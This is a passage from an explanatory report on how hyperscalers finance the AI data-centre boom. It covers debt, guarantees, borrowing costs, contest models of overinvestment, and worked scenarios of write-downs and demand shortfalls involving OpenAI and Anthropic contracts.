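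Adding such different promises together can mislead. A company might owe $10 billion on bonds, have promised rent of $500 million a year for 20 years, have ordered $10 billion of chips, and have guaranteed $10 billion of another company's rent. These add up to $40 billion, but only the bonds are money the company has already received and must pay back. At an interest rate of 6%, the rent is worth about $5.7 billion today. The chips will cost $10 billion, but the company can then use or sell them. The guarantee will cost nothing if the other company pays its own rent.

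The Bank's $4 trillion total includes the full value of the promises without assuming that any of them go wrong, so it is not a forecast of losses either. To forecast the company's losses, an analyst would need to know how likely each promise is to go wrong and how much the company could recover. If the company turned out not to need the chips and resold them for $6 billion, it would lose $4 billion on that order. If the other company stopped paying rent but a new tenant took over half of it, the guarantee would cost $5 billion.

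The figure is still a useful measure of how much future cash the companies have promised. The commitments equal roughly four years of operating cash flow at the level Morgan Stanley forecasts for 2027. Many run for much longer than four years, but Alphabet expected to complete most of its supply agreements by 2030. The Bank warned that the commitments could come under strain if investors became less optimistic about AI revenue.

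### Profits as security for lenders

The hyperscalers' established profits matter even when somebody else supplies the money. The rating agency Standard & Poor's gave Hyperion's bonds an A+, one step below Meta's own rating, although a venture with 90% debt, one unfinished property and one tenant would look risky on its own. The lenders are relying mainly on Meta's ability to pay rent for 20 years or honour its guarantee, and Meta will pay from advertising if AI does not earn enough.

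In the third quarter of 2026 alone, Meta's apps earned more than nine times the yearly interest on Hyperion's debt. Lenders can therefore expect to be repaid even if Hyperion is unprofitable, as long as people keep using Instagram and advertisers keep paying to reach them.

Market power makes those profits easier to predict, although lenders care only that they last. Google's search profits would be equally good security for lenders if they came entirely from a better product. But if they depend on default agreements that a court could ban, a lender who expects repayment in 2049 is also taking a legal risk.

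The strongest companies can also use their credit to support other companies. Van Nieuwerburgh points out that OpenAI and Anthropic had no public credit rating in March 2026 and could not have supported such large projects alone, so they relied on the hyperscalers' credit by renting computing power from them. Alphabet's backstops provide this support more directly.

A company that pays cash for a data centre can spend each dollar of profit only once. A guarantee uses no cash at the start, so the company can use the same profits to back many projects. This works well if only a few of the guarantees ever cost anything. If many came due together, the company would have to pay them from the same cash flow it needed for its bonds, rents and chip orders.

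### Why Oracle pays more

Oracle also has an established business selling databases and other software to companies, and it had an investment-grade rating in March 2026. But its AI plans are much larger relative to its profits. The leases it had signed but not begun equalled about eight years of its operating cash flow, compared with less than one year for Amazon.

Lenders charge it accordingly.

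| Borrower | Debt | Annual interest | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | Dollar bonds, 15 years on average | 4.80% | First quarter of 2026 |
| Hyperion venture | Bonds due by 2049, with Meta's guarantee | 6.58% | October 2025 |
| Oracle | Ten-year bonds | 6.9% | About September 2026 |
| Oracle | 30-year bonds | 7.9% | About September 2026 |

Part of the gap between Alphabet and Oracle reflects timing, because the dates differ and borrowing costs rose around the world during 2026. But the gap is so wide that timing probably doesn't explain all of it. None of the dollar bonds that Alphabet sold in early 2026 pays more than 5.75%, and some run until 2066. Oracle's ten-year bonds also yielded more than Hyperion's much longer ones, even though the Hyperion venture has almost no money of its own.

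Prices for default insurance support the same conclusion. In a credit default swap, a lender pays a yearly fee to a seller, who compensates the lender if the borrower defaults. Suppose insuring $10 million of bonds costs $100,000 a year, or 1%, and investors expect to recover 40% of their money after a default. The seller would break even if the chance of default was about 1.7% a year. The fee is an imperfect forecast because sellers also charge for taking the risk, and charge more when many lenders want protection at once.

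The BIS note found that these fees had risen for the hyperscalers by March 2026, especially for those with lower credit ratings, such as Oracle. It attributed the rise to the volume of new bonds and doubts about whether the projects would pay off. In November the Bank of England also reported that lower-rated borrowers linked to AI were paying a larger premium over safe debt.

If Oracle borrowed enough to cover its $23.7 billion shortfall in the year to May 2026, it would pay about $1.6 billion a year in interest at 6.9%. At Alphabet's rate of 4.80%, the interest would be $1.1 billion. Oracle can afford the extra $500 million or so, but that expense recurs every year and grows with each new round of borrowing. If lenders raised their rates sharply, Alphabet could stop borrowing and build more slowly, while Oracle would have to pay the higher rates or make much deeper cuts.

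## Does the race between rich companies lead to overbuilding?

A company overbuilds when its data centres earn too little to cover their cost and a normal return for investors. An industry can also overbuild while every company makes money, if each one builds mainly to take customers from the others. Economists call this competition a contest. Each competitor pays for its effort whether it wins or loses, as candidates do in an election.

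### A race for a fixed prize

In the simplest contest, *n* companies compete for a prize worth *V*, and each wins a share of it equal to its share of the total spending. If one company spends *x* and its rivals together spend *R*, its profit is:

*profit = V × x ÷ (x + R) − x*

An extra dollar of spending adds *V × R ÷ (x + R)²* to the company's winnings. The company keeps spending until this equals one dollar, because after that an extra dollar wins back less than it costs. If the companies are all alike, they all spend the same amount, so *R* is *(n − 1)x* and the total is *nx*. Putting these into the condition gives:

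*each company's spending = V × (n − 1) ÷ n²*

*total spending = V × (n − 1) ÷ n*

Two companies therefore spend 50% of the prize between them, and five spend 80%. The table shows the result for a prize of $1,000 billion.

| Companies | Each spends ($bn) | Total spending | Each wins | Each keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 250 | 500 | 500 | 250 |
| 5 | 160 | 800 | 200 | 40 |

If all five companies halved their spending to $80 billion each, each would still win $200 billion and would keep $120 billion of it instead of $40 billion. But they could not rely on each other to hold back. If four of them spent $80 billion each, the fifth would profit most by spending about $246 billion, which would win it 43% of the prize and leave it with a profit of $189 billion. Competition law would generally forbid the companies from agreeing to limit their spending.

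Companies in a crowded race also lose more if they overestimate the prize. Suppose it turns out to be worth only $500 billion after the companies have spent their money. In a race between two companies, both would break even, but in a race between five, each would lose $60 billion.

When every competitor has large profits to draw on, cheap internal money leads them to build more but doesn't make them richer. If outside money raised the full cost of each dollar of construction to $1.25, the five companies would build $640 billion of data centres instead of $800 billion. Each would still spend $160 billion in total and keep $40 billion.

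In the simple contest, the prize stays the same however much the companies build. Real data centres provide services that customers want, so 80% is not an estimate of how much AI spending is wasted. The companies in the contest are also identical, choose their spending once, know what the prize is worth and have no debts. Their total spending is always less than *V*, so they never lose money if they judge the prize correctly. Explaining a bust therefore requires adding uncertainty to the model.

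### A model of the AI boom

*The AI investment race* (Rungcharoenkitkul, 2026), a BIS working paper, adds several of these features. Companies compete over time for a few dominant positions, and a latecomer may win very little, so companies have a reason to commit money before they know how much AI will earn. Once they have committed it, they cannot easily cut back if revenue disappoints, so the rush for a head start makes a bust more likely.

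Debt makes a bust more costly because AI hardware is specialised. The most likely buyers for a struggling company's chips are other AI companies, which may also be short of money. For example, a company with chips that cost $10 billion might have to raise $4 billion to repay a loan. If chips sell for 80% of their cost, it has to sell half of them. If several companies are selling and the price drops to 40% of cost, it has to sell them all.

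The model also includes cross-holdings, in which AI companies own shares in their customers. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes how a large cloud company buys shares in an AI lab, which spends much of the money on that company's cloud services. For example, a cloud company might pay $10 billion for shares in a lab that then rents $10 billion of computing power from it. If providing that power costs $6 billion, the cloud company reports a $4 billion profit and owns part of the lab, but has $6 billion less cash. If the lab fails, the cloud company loses a customer and the value of its shares at the same time.

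AI companies often invest in their own suppliers or customers, especially in the largest deals. Frost, Kansal and colleagues (2026), in *Circular relationships among AI firms*, studied investments by AI companies in one another between 2021 and 2025. In 16.1% of the deals, which made up 46.4% of the total value, one company also supplied the other. Such deals can make sense because they help companies secure scarce inputs, and because a supplier may know more about a customer's prospects than an outside investor does.

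Rungcharoenkitkul set the numbers for the model in *The AI investment race* using company accounts and disclosed deals. In the baseline, which the paper calls conservative, companies invest about 1.5 times the amount that the technology's benefits to society justify. Where demand is less elastic, they invest about three times that amount. Larger booms end in deeper busts, and one company's failure can spread to others through their financial links, especially if a few companies dominate the network.

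If companies invest 1.5 times the efficient amount, a third of their spending is excess. The four largest hyperscalers plan to spend $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026, so their excess would be about $240 billion. At three times the efficient amount, it would be about $490 billion. These sums are only illustrative, because Rungcharoenkitkul modelled the whole boom and did not estimate the excess in a single year.

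The BIS's *Annual Economic Report 2026* used the same model to compare a future in which AI brings in all the revenue that companies expect with one in which its productivity is 50% lower and some partnerships between companies break up. The more the companies have committed by 2030, the less the sector has left after paying for construction and debt, and in bad scenarios it makes a loss.

### Which assumptions matter most?

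Rungcharoenkitkul assumed that companies are in a contest, so the result cannot be evidence that they are. The paper calls potential demand for AI "clearly vast" and applies its warning "to the extent that contest motives also shape investment decisions", according to PYMNTS's *BIS Warns That AI Debt Could Turn Boom to Bust*. The BIS's general manager, Pablo Hernández de Cos, went a little further in June 2026, saying that competition for market share might already have caused overinvestment, according to 金融界's *BIS警告：AI投资热潮或酿系统性风险* (2026).

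The result also depends on how much an early lead is worth. In the simple contest, a company that spends twice as much as a rival wins twice the share, and five companies together spend 80% of the prize. If a company had to spend four times as much as a rival to win twice the share, the five would spend only 40%. If spending twice as much won about 2.4 times the share, they would spend the whole prize.

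AI models do not clearly fit the assumption that a few winners will take most of the market. *The Great AI Game*, from the Austrian foreign-policy institute oiip, describes open models, which anyone can download, consistently catching up with the best ones within months. If that continues, a company that spends heavily on a better model cannot keep its lead for long, which makes the lead less valuable. That would not necessarily end the race, because the company may still have to train another expensive model every few months to stay in front.

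Cloud computing fits the assumption better in one respect. Customers rarely change provider, so a company that wins one now can expect to keep it. The difficulty of switching protects profits, and it also makes it more urgent to have capacity ready before a rival does. But several large providers can keep their own customers, so this market does not need to end with one or two winners.

The estimate depends most on how elastic demand is, meaning how much sales rise when prices fall. If new data centres push the price of computing down by 10% and sales rise by 20%, revenue grows by 8%. If sales rise by only 5%, revenue falls by about 5.5%, and the companies have built more capacity to share less revenue. Nobody can yet reliably measure how demand would respond to a large fall in the price of AI, because capacity is currently short.

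The prediction that larger booms lead to larger busts depends less on a race between companies. *Toward a new AI winter?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a model of how technologies spread through networks. In that model, demand recovers quickly after a slump, which leads companies to build too much again. The prediction is more plausible because two models with different mechanisms support it, but neither can show when a bust will come.

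### Is building too little the greater risk?

Executives at Alphabet and Meta have argued that building too little is riskier than building too much. In July 2024 Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors that underinvesting was a far greater risk for the company than overinvesting, since it could find other uses for spare infrastructure. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in September 2025 that wasting a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that moving too slowly was the bigger risk.

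Sales in late 2026 support them. Customers spent $168 billion on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter, up 55% from a year earlier, according to Synergy Research Group. ServerNews' *AWS нарастила выручку на 39 %, но ускорили развитие и конкуренты* (2026) reports that AWS's revenue grew by 39%, its fastest rate since late 2021. Haranas's *AWS Vs. Microsoft Azure Vs. Google Cloud Q3 Earnings Face-Off* (2026) reports that Google Cloud grew by 103% and that Microsoft put Azure's revenue at $133 billion a year. The largest providers grew quickly together, whereas in a contest for a fixed prize one company's gain would be another's loss.

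The companies would also have sold more if they had had more to sell:

- AWS says it has sold out its capacity into 2028, according to Second Order by TKN's *Hyperscalers Stack* (2026).
- Microsoft cut its planned spending for 2026 by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered capacity late, Fitzgerald reports.
- Hock Tan, chief executive of the chip company Broadcom, said it could ship "significantly more" chips but was unsure whether customers could install them on time. Millward (2026), in *Broadcom Q3 Results*, reports that Tan also cited limits on data-centre sites and supplies.
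- Intel could not meet demand because of shortages of memory, packaging and other components, according to EconoTimes' *Alphabet's Capital Spending Outruns Cash Flow as Intel Faces Supply Limits* (2026).

Fast growth in demand also limits the harm from some overbuilding. If a company had 50% more capacity than it needed and demand grew by 55% a year, it would fill the spare capacity in about eleven months. If growth slowed to 15%, that would take almost three years, about half of the six years that Alphabet expects to use its servers.

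This is good evidence that the hyperscalers had not built more than their customers wanted by the autumn of 2026, but weaker evidence about the data centres they are ordering for 2028. The BIS pointed out that shortages can cause overinvestment, because companies sign long contracts to secure future supplies and then have to pay even if demand disappoints. Alphabet's purchase commitments, which rose by more than $200 billion in one quarter, could reflect strong demand, fear of shortages, or both. Some of the demand also comes from AI labs that pay with money from the hyperscalers.

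The race can also be wasteful even when data centres are full. If five companies each train a similar model mainly to keep up with the others, they may use every chip they own, even though two or three of the models would have benefited society almost as much. An executive who says that building too little is the greater risk is describing the risk to one company. This is consistent with the simple contest, in which a company loses if it cuts spending alone, but all five would gain if they cut together.

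*The AI Investment Cycle* (Goswami, 2026) describes the race as a strategic trap, though not necessarily an irrational one, in which heavy investment is the best choice for any large company. Strong sales, if they last, make the trap less harmful because the companies are competing over a growing market, but they do not remove it.

### Defending an established business

*Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) describes the cloud companies' capital spending as partly defensive, because a company that does not invest in AI may lose business customers and partnerships with AI labs. It adds that such spending can still destroy value if the new capacity earns a low return.

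Suppose a data centre costs $10 billion a year to own and run but earns only $6 billion, a loss of $4 billion. Its owner also has a search business that makes $40 billion a year, and without the data centre it would face an extra 15% chance of losing that business to a rival's AI. The data centre therefore saves the owner $6 billion a year on average, which more than covers the loss. A start-up with the same costs and revenue but no search business to protect would not build it.

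Richard Gilbert and David Newbery explained in *Preemptive Patenting and the Persistence of Monopoly* (1982) why a monopolist may pay more to keep a rival out than the rival would pay to get in. If a monopolist makes $40 billion a year, and each company would make $15 billion after a rival entered, keeping the rival out is worth $25 billion a year to the monopolist, while entry is worth only $15 billion a year to the rival. The amounts differ because competition would lower prices for customers, so the two companies together would make less than the monopolist makes alone.

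Building data centres protects a monopoly less well than the patent in Gilbert and Newbery's theory, because rivals can still build their own. Google can improve search with AI, but OpenAI and Microsoft can still offer their own assistants. The companies may therefore spend heavily to defend their markets and end up with roughly the shares they started with. Later research on uncertain innovation, including Jennifer Reinganum's, suggests that challengers may invest more than the leader, since a successful challenger wins new customers while the leader partly replaces its own product.

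Defensive investment is hard to judge from a company's accounts because they don't show the losses it prevented. If Google's search profit stays at its present level, AI spending may have saved it, or the threat may have been exaggerated. A manager can excuse almost any bad investment by claiming that it prevented a loss. The value to society depends on how the company defends itself. Users benefit if Google keeps them by giving better answers, but they lose and shareholders gain if it only makes entry too expensive for a better rival.

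Market power therefore gives a company both the money to build data centres and a reason to build them. The more profit an established business makes above a normal return, the more its owner can lose to a rival, and the lower the return the owner may accept on a data centre that protects that profit.

### Managers with spare cash

In *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers* (1986), the economist Michael Jensen gave another reason to worry about rich companies. Managers often gain power and pay when their company grows, even if its shareholders would be better off with the cash. A manager who needs outside money has to persuade lenders or investors that a project is good, but one with plenty of spare cash can skip that step and may approve projects that return less than their cost of capital. If a company puts $50 billion into data centres that earn 5% a year when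 its shareholders could have earned 9% elsewhere, the shareholders are $2 billion a year worse off.

Jensen's main example was the oil industry. After oil prices rose in the 1970s, oil companies had plenty of cash and kept spending heavily on exploration, even though it returned less than their cost of capital. Some also bought businesses they knew little about. Mobil, for example, bought the owner of the Montgomery Ward department stores. Lamont later found that oil companies cut investment most in the units they had been subsidising. This fits Jensen's account, because those units were the most likely to have received too much.

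Jensen used "free cash flow" more narrowly than accountants do, to mean the cash left after a company has funded every project that returns at least its cost of capital. A hyperscaler can report negative free cash flow and still have wasted cash in Jensen's sense, if some of its data centres were bad investments.

The theory fits the start of the AI boom better than the present. If spare cash were the main reason for the spending, the spending should have slowed as the cash ran out. But the four largest hyperscalers' cash payments for capex grew by 108% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, while their operating cash flow grew by 10.4%, according to 中金在线's *中信建投：AI算力投入与商业化形成联动 继续看好网安、国产GPU及SaaS* (2026). Strong demand and fear of rivals explain this growth in spending better than careless management does.

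Founders with voting control are the clearest case of managers who do not have to persuade anyone. Mark Zuckerberg has long held a majority of the votes at Meta, as Larry Page and Sergey Brin together have at Alphabet, because their shares carry ten votes each. A founder who owned 14 of a company's 100 shares would have 140 of the 226 votes, or 62%, if those 14 carried ten votes each and the rest carried one. Other shareholders could sell their shares but could not replace the founder.

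A founder can support an unprofitable project for years, as Meta's virtual-reality division shows. But the founder also bears part of the loss, and may listen to investors even when they cannot force a change. After Meta's share price collapsed in 2022, the company cut thousands of jobs and reduced its spending plans.

Founder control does not seem to explain much of the difference in how much of their revenue the companies spend on capex. Meta's capex was 54% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, the highest share of the four, but Alphabet's share was lower than Microsoft's, and no founder has a majority of the votes at Microsoft or Amazon. Founder control may matter more in a downturn, when shareholders at Microsoft or Amazon could demand cuts and replace a chief executive who refused to make them.

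### Can lenders restore discipline?

Jensen thought debt could help, because managers cannot spend money they owe to lenders. That works best when a company borrows to pay cash to its shareholders and then has to pay the interest out of its profits. The hyperscalers instead borrow to build more, so debt adds to the money their managers can spend.

The four largest hyperscalers and Oracle added about $350 billion of debt in five years, doubling what they owed, according to a Bloomberg report cited by PYMNTS.

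Before lending to a company, bond buyers mainly check whether it can repay them. Alphabet's and Meta's established profits make loans to them safe, so lenders have no reason to ask whether the data centre is a good idea.

Buyers of new shares have more reason to question a project, because they bear the loss if it fails. Alphabet and Meta have sold shares this year, and Second Order by TKN put Meta's sale at $35 billion. But shareholders can also encourage overbuilding if they are too optimistic. Aldasoro and colleagues warned in January 2026 that share prices implied far better prospects for AI companies than debt markets did.

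The bond market could still limit spending because companies are borrowing so much. AI accounts for nearly half of new investment-grade bonds, according to *The central bank of central banks just released its flagship annual report* (Lichtenberg, 2026). That count must be much broader than the Bank of England's estimate of about 8%, which covers only the hyperscalers. Investors who already hold many AI bonds may demand higher interest to buy more, however safe each company is. The rising cost of default insurance for some AI companies is a sign of this. In June the BIS also warned that companies disclose little about many private deals, which makes it harder for lenders to price them sensibly.

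Debt can even make a weaker company compete more recklessly. James Brander and Tracy Lewis showed in *Oligopoly and Financial Structure* (1986) that shareholders of an indebted company may prefer more aggressive competition, because lenders bear part of the loss if the company fails. Suppose a company owes $80 million and can build either a small data centre that will be worth $100 million, or a large one that has an equal chance of being worth $150 million or $30 million. The small one is worth more on average, but leaves shareholders only $20 million after the company repays its debt. The large one leaves them $70 million half the time and nothing otherwise, or $35 million on average, so they prefer it.

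This temptation is small at Alphabet or Microsoft, which would have to lose far more before their lenders lost anything. It is stronger at companies such as Oracle, whose debts are large compared with their established profits. Lenders already charge Oracle more, so they are likely to restrain the weakest competitors first. In the simple contest for a $1,000 billion prize, if one of five companies dropped out, total spending would fall only from $800 billion to $750 billion, because the remaining four would each increase their spending from $160 billion to $187.5 billion.

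## What would a demand shortfall do to the hyperscalers themselves?

A demand shortfall can occur even while AI revenue is growing. Amazon expects AWS to grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028, which would raise AWS's revenue from $184 billion a year to about $360 billion. If AWS grew by 20% a year instead, its revenue would reach $265 billion, almost $100 billion a year less than Amazon had planned for.

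Andy Wu, a professor at Harvard Business School, gave a similar warning in Harvard's *Should U.S. be worried about AI bubble?* in December 2025. He said that companies building for AI could get into trouble if AI grew more slowly than they hoped, even if it still grew fast.

### How much must AI earn?

A data centre breaks even when its yearly revenue covers the cost of running it, the wear on its buildings and equipment, and a return for investors on the money still tied up in it:

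*revenue needed = running costs + (cost of assets ÷ useful life) + (required return × capital)*

The table shows the first-year revenue needed from $100 billion of new data centres, with $25 billion spent on buildings that last 25 years and $75 billion on equipment. The calculation uses $5 billion a year for power, staff and repairs, and a 10% return for investors. The dollar return that investors need falls in later years, as the company recovers its money.

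| Yearly cost ($bn) | Equipment lasts three years | Equipment lasts six years |
|---|---|---|
| Running costs | 5 | 5 |
| Wear on buildings | 1 | 1 |
| Wear on equipment | 25 | 12.5 |
| Return for investors | 10 | 10 |
| Revenue needed | 41 | 28.5 |

Alphabet expects its servers to last six years. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, assume a four-year life and a required return of 15%. Under their assumptions, $100 billion of AI capital must earn $40 billion a year, plus enough to cover running costs.

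A chip's useful life depends on the market as well as the hardware. An old chip that still works may cost more to run than it earns if newer ones do the same job with much less electricity. While computing power is scarce, customers will rent old chips because they cannot get new ones. In a demand shortfall they could choose newer chips, so the useful life of the older ones would probably shorten just as revenue fell short of expectations.

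Current AI revenue is hard to measure. Microsoft put its AI revenue at $37 billion a year in early 2026. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI told investors its revenue was approaching $50 billion a year at the end of September. A few weeks earlier, a figure of $70 billion had circulated because investors had adjusted OpenAI's revenue to make it comparable with Anthropic's, which includes sales made through cloud companies. Adding the labs' revenue to the hyperscalers' would count some money twice, since the labs spend much of theirs on cloud services. Google and Meta also use AI to sell more advertising, but neither publishes how much that brings in.

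Growth in cloud revenue gives a rougher but more complete comparison. In October, Microsoft published Azure's quarterly revenue in dollars for the first time, reporting $33.2 billion, according to 格隆汇's *Azure业务猛增48%，微软发布“炸裂”业绩* (2026). Together, AWS, Azure and Google Cloud took in about $110 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from about $71 billion a year earlier, an increase of roughly $157 billion at an annual rate.

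Their three owners spent about $530 billion on capex in the year to September 2026, so each $100 of spending came with about $30 of new yearly revenue. That is just enough if equipment lasts six years and far too little if it lasts three. But much of the $530 billion paid for data centres that had not yet opened. The new revenue comes to $55 for each $100 of the roughly $290 billion the companies spent in 2025, which is enough in either case.

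Both comparisons have errors in each direction. Some of the capex went on Amazon's warehouses and Google's own services, while some of the revenue growth came from ordinary cloud services and Google's sales of chips. On balance, AI probably earned enough in late 2026 to pay for the data centres already in use, but it did not yet earn enough to pay for those under construction.

### A company that gets half of what it planned

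Suppose a hypothetical company's established businesses bring in $100 billion a year, in both cash and profit, after replacing their own old equipment. The company has just finished building $300 billion of AI data centres that will last six years, so depreciation is $50 billion a year. It expected the data centres to bring in $90 billion of revenue a year and cost $15 billion a year to run. It would then have had $125 billion a year in total profit and $175 billion in cash, and it planned to spend all of the cash on more data centres.

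Instead, AI revenue is $45 billion. Half-empty data centres still need cooling, repairs and staff, so running costs hardly change and AI brings in only $30 billion of cash. Profit falls to $80 billion before any write-down.

A write-down reduces the value of an asset in the accounts. Under American rules, a company must write down a data centre if the total cash it expects from it, without discounting later payments, is less than that value. This company expects $180 billion over six years from data centres that it values at $300 billion, so it must write them down to their market value. A buyer who wanted a 10% annual return would pay about $131 billion for $30 billion a year over six years. The write-down is therefore about $169 billion, and later depreciation falls to about $22 billion a year.

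| $bn | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash from established businesses | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Cash from AI | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Depreciation | −22 | −22 | −22 |
| Write-down | −169 | 0 | 0 |
| Profit if it stops building | −61 | 108 | 108 |
| Free cash flow if it stops building | 130 | 130 | 130 |
| Free cash flow if it must still pay $170 billion a year | −40 | −40 | −40 |

If the company can stop building at once, it reports a huge loss in the first year but has $130 billion of cash left over. The write-down uses no cash because the company paid for the data centres earlier. Profit then recovers to $108 billion because there is less value left to depreciate, even though business is no better.

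The last row shows a company that cannot stop spending because it has signed leases that cost $30 billion a year and ordered $140 billion of equipment a year for three years. It is $40 billion short each year, so it has to borrow $120 billion in total. If it has no use for the new equipment and writes it off on delivery, it loses $231 billion in the first year and $62 billion in each of the next two.

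Commitments this large are realistic. Spread over five years, Alphabet's $924 billion of purchase commitments would cost about $185 billion a year, slightly more than its operating cash flow in the latest twelve months. But Alphabet has already found buyers for some of the chips, and some of its agreements run longer than five years.

Much depends on the resale value of unwanted equipment. The company in the example could avoid borrowing if it resold each year's deliveries for 29% of what it paid. If it got half of what it paid, it would have $30 billion a year to spare. But it might not get even 29% if other AI companies were selling at the same time.

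The company would survive even if it could not resell anything. The $120 billion it borrowed is less than one year's cash from its businesses, and it could repay the debt in little more than a year after the orders end. Lenders would probably support it if they still expected its established businesses to bring in $100 billion. If that $100 billion also fell by a fifth, the company would have to borrow $180 billion.

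A smaller shortfall may not show up in the accounts until much later. If AI revenue were a quarter below plan, the company would expect to receive $315 billion over six years. That is more than the data centres' $300 billion book value, so the company would not write them down, even though a buyer would pay only about $229 billion for them.

A write-down can also happen while sales are good, if chips wear out or become outdated sooner than expected. A company that pays $60 billion for servers and expects to use them for six years still values them at $30 billion after three. If it has to replace them then, it must write off that $30 billion at once and buy new servers three years early. It would have overstated its profit by $10 billion in each of the first three years.

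### Two customers with $1.4 trillion of contracts

In the example, the established businesses keep earning $100 billion a year after demand for AI falls short. The real companies' established businesses are more closely tied to AI, and a large part of the cloud companies' future revenue depends on OpenAI and Anthropic.

AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) adds up signed contracts for AI computing power, counting some at the maximum the customer may spend. OpenAI's contracts total $730.4 billion and Anthropic's total $671.5 billion. The next-largest buyer, Microsoft, has contracts totalling $70.9 billion.

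The table compares some of these contracts with each supplier's backlog, which is contracted revenue that the supplier has not yet earned. The percentages are upper limits because the labs have already used part of some contracts.

| Supplier | Contracts with the two labs ($bn) | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | about 300, all OpenAI | 54% of its $553 billion backlog in February 2026 |
| Microsoft | about 295, mostly OpenAI | 44% of its $677 billion backlog in September 2026 |
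| Google | at least 121, Anthropic | 21% of its $568 billion backlog in September 2026 |
| Amazon | 248, both labs | 16 months of AWS revenue |

OpenAI paid Microsoft $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about 11% of Microsoft's revenue, according to dasTECHNO's *Microsoft Quartalszahlen* (2026). If that figure is right and OpenAI was taking in $50 billion a year, or $12.5 billion a quarter, about four fifths of its revenue went to Microsoft, and it needed investors' money to cover much of its other costs.

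Anthropic's contracts look firmer than OpenAI's. Sean reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (2026) that Anthropic's filings for its stock-market listing disclose minimum payments it must make even if it doesn't use the computing power. Google is due at least $121.3 billion, Amazon $110.0 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion. Anthropic owes the money only as the suppliers deliver, and it can end a contract if the supplier seriously breaches it and doesn't fix the breach. For most of OpenAI's contracts, AIStockWire found no published cancellation terms.

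But a firm contract is worth little if the customer runs out of money. Anthropic's revenue passed $30 billion a year in April 2026, up from about $9 billion at the end of 2025, according to *Anthropic IPO Preview*. Its minimum payments to the three companies equal about nine years of revenue at April's rate, or about three years if revenue tripled again. If revenue stopped growing, the hyperscalers would have to accept less money or bankrupt one of their largest customers, and would then have to find someone else to use the computing power.

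### When a supplier funds its customer

The labs get part of their money from the hyperscalers and spend much of it on the same companies' cloud services, an arrangement known as circular financing. In April 2026, Amazon agreed to invest $5 billion in Anthropic and up to $20 billion more later, and Anthropic agreed to spend more than $100 billion with Amazon over ten years, according to Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026). Microsoft made a similar deal in November 2025, investing up to $5 billion while Anthropic committed $30 billion to Azure.

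Amazon's investment covers at most a quarter of what Anthropic promised to spend, and Microsoft's covers a sixth. Most of the money must come from Anthropic's customers and other investors, so the hyperscalers are not just getting their own money back. But the investment usually comes early, while the spending is spread over years. If Anthropic received all $25 billion from Amazon at the start and spent $10 billion a year with AWS, it could pay its bills with Amazon's money for two and a half years. During that time, AWS's revenue would be weak evidence of whether Anthropic had a sustainable business.

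The hyperscalers also report a profit when their stakes in the labs rise in value, even if they sell nothing. Sharma (2026), in *Antitrust Enforcement Can Deflate the AI Bubble Before the Public Pays*, describes this as a second financial loop beside the cloud contracts. Changes in the value of these stakes have had a very large effect on reported profit this year. Amazon booked a gain of $53.4 billion in the second quarter of 2026, which includes some other income, according to Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Booked a $53.4 Billion Gain, Mostly From Anthropic*. Alphabet's figures, from 凤凰网's *投资亏损86亿美元，谷歌母公司第三季度净利润下降25%、股价大跌10%* (2026) and other reports, include its stake in SpaceX. 凤凰网 reports an investment loss of $8.6 billion and a 25% fall in net profit for the third quarter.

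| Gain or loss before tax ($bn) | Amazon | Alphabet |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025 | 9.5 | 10.7 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 16.8 | about 28.7 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 53.4 | 99.0 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | no large gain | −8.7 |

Alphabet's gain in the second quarter was more than twice its operating profit of $40.8 billion. Microsoft's results from its stake in OpenAI were much smaller. It lost $3.1 billion on the stake in the third quarter of 2025 and gained $0.2 billion a year later.

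These gains are not part of operating profit, and they bring in no cash to pay for data centres unless the company sells the shares. A demand shortfall would lower the value of those shares just when a hyperscaler most needed the money from selling them.

### Search, advertising and office software

Google's search business could suffer if AI succeeds. Growth in search revenue slowed from 19% in the first quarter of 2026 to 17% in the second and 12% in the third, below the 15% analysts had expected for that quarter, according to *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (Gerut, 2026). David Wagner, a fund manager at Aptus Capital Advisors, wrote that investors feared "AI cannibalizing the franchise".

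People have not abandoned Google so far. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that the number of searches was growing at its fastest rate in five years, Xinhua reported. However, clicks on Google's advertisements rose by 8% in the third quarter, compared with 11% over the first nine months of the year, while the price per click rose by 4% in both periods, according to Rijo. Growth in clicks would slow if AI answers satisfied people before they reached an advertisement, but one quarter is not enough to show that this is the cause.

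The threat that chatbots pose to Google's search revenue partly offsets the risk of a demand shortfall. If people lose interest in AI, they will probably keep using ordinary search. If they prefer chatbots, Google may lose search revenue but earn more from its own chatbot and from renting out computing power. Alphabet would fare worst if people left search for chatbots that earn very little.

Advertising also rises and falls with the economy. Google sold $82.0 billion of advertising in the third quarter and paid $16.4 billion of it to partners such as Apple. If sales fell by 10%, Google would lose $8.2 billion of revenue and save about $1.6 billion in payments to partners. If its other costs stayed the same, Google Services' profit would fall by $6.6 billion, or 17%.

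Meta depends on advertising even more. Amazon is less obviously exposed, but it sold $19.6 billion of advertising in the same quarter, according to Xinhua's *Amazon Q3 net sales rise 12 pct, net income declines* (2026). A 10% fall in those sales could cost it almost a fifth of the profit it made outside AWS.

A recession could reduce spending on advertising and AI at the same time. A collapse in AI investment could itself cause a recession, if falling share prices and cancelled construction led consumers and companies to spend less. The hyperscalers would then lose advertising profit, even from advertisers with no connection to AI.

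Microsoft's office software is probably the large established business that depends least on AI demand. Companies pay for each employee who uses it, and they need it whether or not AI succeeds. 格隆汇 reported that revenue from the business version of Microsoft 365 grew 17–18% in the third quarter. Paid users grew 5%, down from 7% before, so most of the revenue growth came from higher revenue per user, some of which may depend on AI features.

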